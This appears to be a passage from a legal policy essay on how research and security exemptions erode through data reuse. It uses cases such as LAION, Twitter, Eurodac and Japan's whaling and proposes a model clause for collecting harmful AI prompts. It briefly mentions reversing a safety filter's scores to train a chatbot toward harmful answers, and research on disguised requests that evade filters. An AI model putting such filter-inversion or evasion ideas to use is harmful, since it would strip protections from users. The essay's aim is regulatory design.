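LAION's dataset and UK Biobank's records moved to new users while the wording of the exemptions stayed the same. Training on human feedback also moved from safety research into ChatGPT, but this downstream reuse did not erode an exemption, because no rule restricted the original research.

Lawmakers widened the purposes of Eurodac twice. Britain has written a broad definition of research into its data protection law, and the EU may do the same. By contrast, the European Parliament and Council gave more organisations permission to test AI for bias but kept the conditions.

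Twitter's case comes closest to collecting data under a false purpose. It asked users for contact details for security purposes for eight months before it began matching email addresses with advertisers' lists, so it may have collected the earliest addresses honestly and reused them later. Its requests after that were misleading when it made them, because it was already using addresses for advertising.

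Limits on a power can also erode through a safeguard rollback, in which the conditions on the power weaken while its purpose stays much the same. The legal scholar Markus Naarttijärvi describes a Swedish example in *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). In 2008 Sweden let its signals intelligence agency collect data from cables that cross the border, but did not let the police direct the collection. In 2013 it gave the national police and the security service that right, on the condition that they not receive intelligence about matters under criminal investigation.

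Sweden removed that limit in 2019 and instead barred the two bodies from using the intelligence in criminal investigations. The government had a sensible reason, since the old rule would have required the agency to stop reporting on a planned terrorist attack as soon as the police opened an investigation into it.

The US exemption for security research also lost conditions, but this wasn't erosion, because those conditions had done little to keep research honest. The Swedish limits, by contrast, had kept foreign intelligence separate from policing.

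### Documented and predicted erosion

The evidence is strongest for Twitter and Eurodac. Twitter admitted the practice, although it settled before any court ruled on the charge of deception. The changes to Eurodac are in the text of the regulations.

It is harder to say whether LAION's exemption held. Its commercial reuse is well documented, but two German courts have ruled that this doesn't affect LAION's right to the exemption. The reuse still undermines lawmakers' assumption that the exemption would do rights holders minimal harm.

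Most of the other examples are predictions. No one has documented a hospital's depression model reaching an insurer, or an intelligence agency lending the police a face-recognition system to avoid the AI Act. The antitrust bill, the draft treaty and the proposed ban on superintelligence are not in force, so their exemptions can't have eroded yet.

A post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy reasonably advises readers to judge slippery-slope predictions like these by looking for the specific mechanism that would cause the slide, rather than dismissing them or accepting them uncritically. For research models, part of the mechanism is already visible, because developers share models freely and seldom pass on restrictive licence terms. For the intelligence agency's loan, there is an opportunity and a plausible motive, but no comparable record of behaviour.

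Swedish surveillance legislation also shows how one exception can be used to justify the next. A law from the early 1970s allowed preventive surveillance of suspected terrorists whom Sweden could not deport, usually no more than three people a year. After the murder of Prime Minister Olof Palme in 1986, a committee considered extending the law and called further exceptions "out of the question". In 2007 the government extended preventive surveillance anyway, and cited the old law as evidence that the new one was not a major change. Naarttijärvi found that later reforms relied on earlier ones in the same way.

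### What distinguishes the cases

**Copying.** People kept using datasets that LAION and Microsoft had withdrawn, because copies were already in circulation. Copying therefore makes reuse hard to reverse, but reuse can begin without it. Twitter matched phone numbers on its own systems, and police search Eurodac's fingerprints in the central database. Threat indicators circulate freely but have few other uses, and there is little sign of misuse. The range of other uses therefore seems to matter more than the ease of copying.

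The AI Act regulates some later uses of research models. A company that puts one into a high-risk product must comply with the Act, whoever trained the model. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier therefore go too far in saying that the reuse of trained models is outside the scope of both the GDPR and the AI Act. But neither law ties a model's use to the purpose of its training data.

Twitter doesn't fit this explanation. An FTC order already bound it when it began using security details for advertising, and it kept doing so for more than five years. A duty on the later user does little if nobody can detect a breach. The security research exemption doesn't fit either, because it has held even though it probably doesn't bind people who read a published finding.

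**Visibility.** Twitter's users couldn't see how the company matched their details, and the Hungarian regulator learned of Digi's test database only after a hacker found it. But Eurodac expanded even though the EU published every proposal. Seeing a reuse helps mainly those who can act on it. Carmakers can oppose the security research exemption every three years and a photographer can sue LAION, but asylum seekers have no comparable power.

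Funta and Kohlenz write in *Purpose limitation and machine learning under the GDPR* that secondary uses of data have become central to competitive strategy in digital commerce. That fits Twitter, but not LAION or Eurodac. LAION gave its dataset away, and Stability used it commercially. Eurodac gave the police a way to identify suspects, and nobody needed to make a profit. The benefit of reuse can therefore go to someone who never relied on the exemption.

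Security researchers can gain a good deal from using their exemption as intended, because publishing a flaw can bring them a reputation or a reward. This may help explain why the exemption has held, but it can't be the whole explanation, since criminals also pay for unpublished flaws.

### Function creep and democratic choice

Before Koops defined function creep, scholars often used the term without explaining it, and they disagreed about what was wrong with function creep itself. In his 2021 analysis, he connects it with older ideas such as ratchet effects, in which a change is much easier to make than to reverse.

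In *The concept of function creep*, Koops distinguishes function creep from innovation. Both can change what a system does, but with function creep, people don't sufficiently acknowledge that the change is transformative and needs discussion. A new use can therefore be objectionable partly because nobody debated it, even if people might have approved it after a debate.

Kornweitz, in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, objects that this treats repurposing as an exception when it is normal. Developers build face recognition so that customers can adapt it to new tasks. Calling one of those tasks "creep" also assumes that somebody has already settled the system's proper purpose, and Kornweitz asks who. Two articles in the Dutch journal *Justitiële verkenningen* similarly describe function creep as inherent in innovation and in policymaking. These arguments are theoretical, so they don't establish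 how often function creep happens.

Kornweitz also gives an example of useful repurposing. Researchers found that a system for scoring patients' health risks rated black patients as healthier than equally sick white patients, because it used the cost of past care as a substitute for need and less had been spent on black patients. Kornweitz counts the researchers' work as function creep. That applies the term loosely, because auditing a system doesn't give it a new purpose, but a ban on all reuse could prevent such audits.

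Koops's criterion is harder to apply when a legislature changes the purpose openly. The EU acknowledged the change to Eurodac by debating police access and attaching conditions. Privacy International's *The EURODAC debate* still treated the proposal as part of a larger problem of authorities breaking promises they made when collecting personal information. The objection is strongest for old records, because Eurodac keeps asylum applicants' data for ten years, according to EU Migration Law Blog's *The Transformation of Eurodac from an Asylum Tool into an Immigration Database*. Police could therefore search fingerprints given in 2012 for years after the law changed in 2015.

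A public vote is good evidence of a legitimate choice about data that people will give in future, especially if they can refuse. It is weaker evidence for data that people have already been required to provide. For those data, it is more useful to ask, as the German court did, whether the new purpose would have justified collecting them in the first place.

By this standard, police access to the older Eurodac records looks like erosion, at least for searches that would not have justified taking the fingerprints. The US government's wide use of shared threat information looks more like a democratic choice, because the Act allowed it from the start. The wider permission for bias testing is also easier to defend, because lawmakers explained the public interest in it and many of the people whose data companies use stand to benefit.

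### The limits of the comparison

Most of these cases became known because something went wrong or somebody sued. An exemption that works leaves few records, since nobody has a reason to write about a researcher who finishes a study and deletes the data. No one has measured how often reuse occurs, and for most exemptions nobody knows how many people rely on them.

If one kind of reuse is harder to discover, it can also look less common than it is. Suppose companies secretly reuse data internally 200 times and outsiders discover 5 per cent of those cases, while other people reuse public datasets 50 times and outsiders discover 80 per cent. The known cases would then be 10 internal and 40 public, so public reuse would appear four times as common as internal reuse, when the reverse was true.

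Eight cases are also too few to separate the effects of four factors. The security research exemption has a regular renewal process, motivated opponents and a condition on findings, and any of these might explain its record. That record could still change, as Sweden's limit on preventive surveillance did after more than 30 years, when the government extended the practice in 2007.

A better study would start with a list of exempt projects and follow all of them, whether or not anyone complained. The AI Act's sandboxes may make this possible, because authorities must publish a short summary of each project that reuses personal data under Article 59. Some years later, researchers could check who was using the resulting models and for what.

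## How to draft an exemption that survives reuse

Drafters can't foresee every later use of work done under an exemption, but they can decide which uses the exemption covers and who must prove that a use qualifies. Stricter wording also prevents some honest work, and an invented example shows how much.

Suppose a law requires a licence to collect harmful prompts, such as requests for help building weapons, because a large collection could show people how to get dangerous answers. The law exempts AI safety research. In January a company's safety lab collects 50,000 such prompts without a licence. In June it trains a filter on them, a small model that scores any text from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful), and publishes a paper. In October the product team uses the filter to train a commercial chatbot, penalising the chatbot whenever the filter flags one of its answers.

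The October use is both protective and commercial. The chatbot refuses dangerous requests more often, and the company can sell it to schools that would not have bought it before. Someone else with the filter could reverse the scoring and train a chatbot to give harmful answers.

### Permitted acts or stated intent

An exemption can depend on intent, as in "A laboratory may collect harmful prompts for safety research," or it can list permitted acts, as in "A laboratory may collect harmful prompts, store them on a secure server and measure whether a filter detects them." The list makes it harder to pass off other work as research, because an inspector can check most of it from server logs. But it covers only what the drafters thought of. This one doesn't mention training a filter, so a lab that used the prompts to train one would break the law.

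India's data protection act of 2023 has a closed list of situations in which an organisation may process personal data without consent, including medical emergencies, disasters and some employment purposes. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a company that wants to train AI on customer data must therefore get fresh consent, anonymise the data or give up the plan if the customers' original consent did not cover training. The list still leaves some doubt, because one item covers data that people voluntarily provided for a specified purpose, and a closely related purpose might qualify.

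Each item on a list also needs to be narrow. The Code of Virginia's *Consumer Data Protection Act* exempts public-interest research only if an independent body, such as an ethics board, approves and monitors it. The same section exempts a company's "internal research to develop, improve, or repair products, services, or technology" without requiring such approval, so a company that expects an ethics board to refuse its study has a reason to call it product research.

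### Sole or primary purpose

A sole-purpose test ("solely for safety research") stops a company from adding a token study to a commercial project and claiming the exemption for both. Under this test, collecting the prompts was unlawful if the company already planned the chatbot in January. Under a primary-purpose test ("primarily for safety research"), the collection was still lawful if research was the main reason for it. A court would have to decide whether to judge which reason was the main one by money, staff time or expected benefit.

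If nobody thought of the chatbot until October, the collection passes both tests, and neither restricts what happens next. The sole-purpose test is therefore harder on a lab that hoped from the start to make products safer than on one that never considered it, and it gives companies a reason not to write their plans down.

Although the word "sole" tightens an exemption, it weakens a prohibition. The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, passed in 2025, forbids developing an AI system with "the sole intent" of producing child sexual abuse images. A developer who also meant the system to produce legal pornography could argue that the ban doesn't apply.

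### Output conditions

An output condition would deal with the October decision directly: "The laboratory may use the prompts, and any model trained on them, only for safety research." The product team then couldn't use the filter, regardless of when the company first thought of using it, but the chatbot would go on sale with weaker protection.

Virginia's law contains an output condition for personal data. A company that processes data under the exemptions may not process them for "any purpose other than those expressly listed in this section", unless another part of the law allows it. The processing must also be necessary and proportionate. Internal product research is a listed purpose, so a company could probably still use data from a study approved by an ethics board for that research. Like the AI Act's conditions for bias testing, the restriction covers the data but not a model trained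 on them.

Drafters also have to decide what happens after a breach. If the lab loses the exemption altogether, its January collection becomes unlawful retroactively, and the researchers could be punished for a decision the product team made. Penalising only the later use is fairer.

An exemption for violations found through testing may also need a condition. Under the Texas AI law, a company can't be held liable for a violation that it discovers through testing, including red teaming. This removes a reason to avoid testing, but the provision doesn't make the protection depend on fixing the problem, which would have taken only a few more words.

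### Re-entry clauses and the Texas model

Texas has a re-entry clause written specifically for AI training. Since 2009, its biometric law has required companies to inform people and get their consent before capturing a fingerprint, a voiceprint, an eye scan or a record of hand or face geometry for a commercial purpose. The current text is in the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code*. A company that holds such an identifier may not sell or disclose it, with a few exceptions, and must store it carefully and destroy it within a year after the purpose for collecting it expires. According to the Texas Attorney General's *Texas Capture Or Use Of Biometric Identifier Act*, only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and penalties can reach $25,000 per violation.

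The 2025 AI law added two exemptions that took effect in January 2026. One covers the use of identifiers to develop, train or offer AI systems, unless somebody uses a system "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a specific individual". The other covers AI for security and for dealing with fraud, harassment or any other illegal activity.

Subsection (e) contains the exemptions, and Subsection (f) limits reuse. If an identifier captured to train an AI system is "subsequently used for a commercial purpose not described by Subsection (e)", whoever possesses it must then follow the law's "provisions for the possession and destruction of a biometric identifier" and faces the law's penalties.

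Suppose a company captures 10,000 voiceprints to train speech software. A year later it sells them to an advertiser that wants to guess people's ages from their voices. Advertising isn't an exempt purpose, so the ban on selling applies again. The rule also binds the advertiser once it holds and uses the voiceprints, even though it didn't capture them.

The wording has several weaknesses:

- **It covers the identifier and not the model.** If the company sells the trained software and keeps the voiceprints to itself, subsection (f) doesn't apply. Offering AI systems is itself an exempt purpose.
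- **It doesn't restore consent.** The company can't go back and ask people before it captured their voices, but the law could have required it to ask before the new use.
- **The exempt purposes are broad.** Moving voiceprints from training to fraud detection doesn't trigger the clause.
- **The deadline for destruction is vague.** A company that keeps improving its software can say that the purpose of training has not expired.

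The Security Industry Association, a trade group, reads the clause more broadly in *Groundbreaking Texas AI Law Also Brings Needed Clarity* (2025). It applies the duties of notice, consent and destruction to technology that somebody later deploys for biometric identification outside the exempt purposes. But subsection (f) does not mention notice or consent, and it concerns identifiers, not technology. The word "unless" in the training exemption supports the association's view better, because it seems to withdraw the whole exemption from systems that identify individuals.

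An earlier Texas bill would have applied the duties when somebody used an identifier for "another and separate commercial purpose". A court would have had to decide how separate two purposes must be. Under the enacted clause, it can compare the new use with a list. This is easier to apply, but the long list exempts more reuse.

If the Texas clause were copied into the law on harmful prompts, it would not affect the October use, because the product team uses the filter and never touches the prompts. A re-entry clause for the filter has to name the model and specify which duties return: "Anyone who uses a model trained on the prompts for a purpose other than safety research must hold a licence." This wording is closer to recital 24 of the AI Act, which applies the Act to a national security system once somebody uses it for another purpose.

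The four wordings give different results for the chatbot. The table uses the output condition quoted above and the re-entry clause that names the model.

| Clause | The company planned the chatbot in January | The company first thought of it in October | Another company obtains the filter and trains its own chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sole purpose | Collecting the prompts was unlawful. | No limit | No limit |
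| Primary purpose | Lawful if research was the main reason | No limit | No limit |
| Output condition | The company may not use the filter. | The same | No limit, because the condition binds only the laboratory |
| Re-entry clause | The company may use the filter if it gets a licence. | The same | The other company needs a licence too. |

The re-entry clause is the only one of the four that applies to the other company, and it still allows the filter to be used in products. But it requires a licence, and if getting one takes a year, a small developer may sell its chatbot without the filter.

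### Burden of proof and records

Virginia requires a company that relies on an exemption to prove that its processing qualifies and stays within the limits on reuse. The Schiff and Banks antitrust bill similarly requires developers to prove their purpose. Without such a rule, a regulator would have to prove what the developer intended at the time. Texas's AI law instead presumes that a company used reasonable care until the state shows otherwise.

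A duty to prove a purpose depends on good records. According to *AI Model Registries* (2024), official registers of medical devices, pesticides and chemicals already require developers to state an intended use. The paper warns that this is harder for AI, because developers train language models to predict the next word, but people use them to write whole texts. It suggests simple descriptions, such as "generates text from prompts". That description is easy to write, but it would not help anyone decide whether a particular later use was allowed.

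*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an assessment catalogue, has a more useful requirement. A developer that relies on consent must document that its model uses personal data only for the authorised purpose, and justify why less sensitive data would not be enough. For the filter, the equivalent would be a dated note from January giving the research question, the number of prompts and the people with access, and another from October, when the product team asks for the filter. A lab can still write a misleading note, but the dated record makes it harder to change its story later.

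### Limits on scale and the whaling figures

A limit on scale stops a lab from using a small study to justify a large collection. A fixed quantity, like the one-tonne limit in the EU's chemicals law, is easy to check but suits data poorly, since 50,000 prompts may be too few for one study and far too many for another. The alternative is a standard, such as "The laboratory may collect no more prompts than its stated research reasonably requires."

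The International Court of Justice's *Whaling in the Antarctic* shows how a court can apply such a standard without judging whether the science is good. The judges accepted that Japan's second programme could broadly be called scientific research, but Japan lost because the treaty exempts only killing "for purposes of" research, which the court treated as a separate requirement. The court expected Japan to explain the objective basis for the permits, and the figures below show where that explanation was inadequate.

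| What the court compared | Figures | The problem |
|---|---|---|
| The old programme and the new one | The old one allowed at most 440 minke whales in its last season. The new one killed 853 in its first. | The two had similar aims and methods, so the new aims did not explain the increase. |
| Short and long studies | Detecting one particular fall in the pregnancy rate took 663 minke whales a year over six years, or 87 a year over 12. | Japan used six years for minke whales and 12 for the two larger species, and gave inconsistent reasons. |
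| The sample needed and the sample planned | Japan's scientists calculated that one measurement needed at least 131 fin whales and 131 humpbacks a year. The plan set 50 of each. | The samples were too small for the programme's own aims. |
| The plan and the catch | Japan planned 850 minke whales a year and killed about 450 on average. In seven seasons it killed 18 fin whales and no humpbacks. | Japan did not change its aims or targets to fit. |
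| The catch and the results | After about 3,600 minke whales, Japan pointed to two peer-reviewed papers, based on seven whales and two whales. | The papers did not concern the programme's aims. |

A technical choice such as the length of a study can greatly change how many whales it needs. The six-year version needs 3,978 whales over the whole study, and the 12-year version needs 1,044. The court objected that the research plan seldom explained such choices, although they consistently led to a total of about 850. That supported Australia's argument that Japan had picked the total first and fitted the science to it. The court did not hold that Japan should have chosen 12 years.

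The International Court of Justice ruled against Japan's research whaling permits by twelve votes to four. The head of Japan's fisheries agency had told parliament that the whaling programme was "necessary to achieve a stable supply of minke whale meat". The court used the remark only to answer Japan's argument that research whaling, unlike commercial whaling, also takes species of little value.

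A court could examine the lab's 50,000 prompts in the same way. Suppose the lab expects its filter to miss about 5 per cent of harmful prompts and wants to measure that rate to within one percentage point, with 95 per cent confidence. The standard formula for the sample size is *n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *e*², where *p* is the expected rate and *e* the margin of error. With *p* = 0.05 and *e* = 0.01, the lab needs about 1,825 prompts. For a margin of half a point, it needs about 7,300.

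Training the filter takes more prompts than testing it, and no simple formula gives the number. But the lab can train on 5,000, then 10,000, then 20,000 prompts, and record when the results stop improving. If they level off at 20,000, the lab needs another reason for using more, such as covering rare kinds of request. A reason that makes sense only for a commercial chatbot is not enough.

This standard gives researchers less certainty than a number would, and it may discourage them from changing a plan when early results surprise them. It also has to work when an exempt party tries again, as Japan soon did by proposing a smaller Antarctic programme. An expert panel of the International Whaling Commission found that the new plan "does not demonstrate the need for lethal sampling", according to Mongabay's *Expert panel rebukes Japan's new whaling proposal* (2015), but Japan went ahead and killed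 333 whales a year.

Japan left the whaling convention on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling the next month, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Whaling in Japan*. The Associated Press report *Japan resumes commercial whaling, seen as face-saving end* gives a quota of 227 whales for the rest of that year, all in Japan's own waters. The judgment reduced the research catch but didn't make Japan give up whaling. A company can't withdraw from a national law as Japan withdrew from the convention, but it can move its research abroad.

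### Deleting data and models

A duty to delete stops anyone from putting a collection to new uses years later. It works only if both sides can identify the date when the deletion period starts. When an employer collects a worker's biometric identifiers for security, Texas law presumes that this purpose expires when the employment ends, and the employer then has a year to destroy the identifiers. For the prompts, the clause could start the period when the lab publishes its results.

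As with bias testing, nobody can repeat the work once the data are gone. The lab also can't retrain the filter on the old prompts when people find new ways to phrase dangerous requests. An independent archive could keep a copy for these purposes, but this would add expense and create another place from which the prompts could leak.

If the exemption also routinely required deleting the filter, every product that contains it would lose protection. Deleting a model makes more sense as a penalty for breaking the exemption's terms, as in the FTC's orders to delete models built on misused data.

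### Sunset and review

A clause that ends the exemption after five years forces lawmakers to reconsider it, but they can renew it without learning anything. Japan launched its second research whaling programme in November 2005, more than a year before scientists finished reviewing the first. A better clause would allow renewal only after an independent body publishes a review of how people used the outputs.

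A time limit can also apply to each project. The international court thought Japan's open-ended research programme should have had a "time frame with intermediary targets". Texas lets companies test AI in a state sandbox without the usual licences, but only "for a limited time and on a limited basis".

An expiry date creates uncertainty. Congress has let the 2015 cybersecurity law lapse twice while arguing about other matters. If the exemption for prompts lapsed in the middle of a study, the lab's collection would become illegal to hold. The clause should therefore let existing projects finish and, like the 2015 law, keep the limits on outputs in force afterwards.

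### A model clause

The following clause is an illustration and comes from no actual law.

1. A registered laboratory may collect harmful prompts without a licence, and train models on them, to test or improve protection against harmful uses of AI.
2. Before collecting, the laboratory must record what it wants to find out, how many prompts it needs and why fewer would not do.
3. Nobody may use the prompts for another purpose. The laboratory must delete them within a year after it publishes its results or ends the project, but an approved archive may keep a copy for checking the results.
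4. Anyone may use a model trained on the prompts to detect or refuse harmful requests. Any other commercial use of the model requires a licence.
5. A person who had no reason to know how a model was made breaks subsection 4 only by continuing after a warning from the regulator.
6. Whoever relies on subsection 1 must prove that they followed subsections 1 to 3.
7. Nothing in this section restricts the use of published findings.
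8. Subsections 1 and 2 expire after five years unless the legislature renews them after an independent published review. Projects already under way may finish.

Under this clause the October use is lawful without a licence, because the filter trains the chatbot to refuse harmful requests. If the company instead sold insurers a score showing which users had typed alarming things, it would need a licence. The regulator could decide by borrowing the German re-collection test and asking whether it would have let anyone collect the prompts for that purpose.

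The clause separates protective uses from other uses, rather than research from product development, so a company gains nothing by hiding a commercial plan. But a company can also register its product team as a laboratory and describe much of its ordinary work as protection. The record in subsection 2 limits how many prompts it can collect that way, but it can inflate the number by demanding more accuracy than it needs, much as Australia accused Japan of doing.

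The word "commercial" in subsection 4 leaves a worse gap. A hobbyist could reverse the filter's scores to train a chatbot to give harmful answers, then release it for free. Removing the word would close the gap, but a harmless student project would then need a licence too. The drafters could instead ban using the filter to make a model more willing to give harmful answers, with an exception for registered laboratories that study such models.

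A company could also avoid the clause by copying the filter. It could have the filter score a million ordinary sentences, then train a second filter on the scores. Subsection 4 wouldn't cover the second filter, because no one trained it on the prompts. Adding "or on the output of such a model" would cover it, but would also cover the chatbot and perhaps every model that later learned from the chatbot's answers. A narrower addition would cover only models that do the same job as the original filter. A court could test for this by giving both models the same texts.

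### Objections to strict drafting

Once a finding is published, an exemption can't retract it, however well it is drafted. If the lab's paper explains which disguised requests get past most filters, attackers can read it too. Keeping the finding secret would prevent other developers from fixing the weakness, so subsection 7 allows publication despite the risk. The lab can reduce that risk by telling affected developers first and leaving working examples out of the paper.

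Data are a little easier to control than findings. *Catch-Only-One* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a way of altering data before release so that they work with one authorised model and not with others. Any model ignores some changes to its input, so the method makes large changes that the authorised model ignores but that confuse models that are sensitive to them. In tests on image models and models that handle both images and text, the authorised model kept its accuracy while the others failed. But the method controls only which model can use the data, so the holder of the authorised model can still use the data for a new purpose. It also can't protect copies that a lab has already released unaltered.

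It would be unfair to punish a start-up that downloads a filter in good faith, not knowing that it came from exempt research. Drafters can largely meet this objection. Virginia's law protects a company that lawfully passes on personal data without knowing that the recipient intends to break the law. It also protects a recipient from liability for the sender's breach. But a rule based on actual knowledge rewards people who avoid asking, so subsection 5 uses "no reason to know".

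Labels help show what a later user should have known. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024) found projects whose documentation warns that a model is only for research and not for production. A company that ignored such a warning could hardly claim good faith. But developers often drop restrictive terms when they build on each other's models, so many later users will never see the warning, and the regulator would have to find and warn them one by one.

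Keeping records is a burden on small teams, but they can manage it if the law asks for little. When the Texas attorney general investigates a complaint under the state's AI law, he may ask for a "high-level description" of a system's purpose, the type of data used to train it and a few similar items. A two-person team could keep a page like that up to date, but it would struggle to run isolated servers and keep detailed access logs. A law that required those should let small teams use a university's or a regulator's system, though some teams would still give up.

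The hardest objection to answer is that strict limits keep safety tools out of products. Most people use AI through commercial products, so a filter that stays in a laboratory doesn't protect them. Texas offers some evidence that legal risk has this effect. Biometric Update's *Texas and Colorado take diverging paths on biometric privacy* reports that, before the 2025 exemptions, many vendors held back biometric security systems from Texas customers because the law did not define "commercial purpose". This is better evidence about the effect of vague limits than of strict ones, and some people will think Texans were better off without the systems.

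The model clause answers this objection for filters by allowing protective uses in advance. That doesn't work for a method that makes a model both safer and more capable, as training on human feedback did. Exempting such a method also helps the company build a stronger product, but if drafters require a licence instead, some products will be less safe until the regulator grants it.
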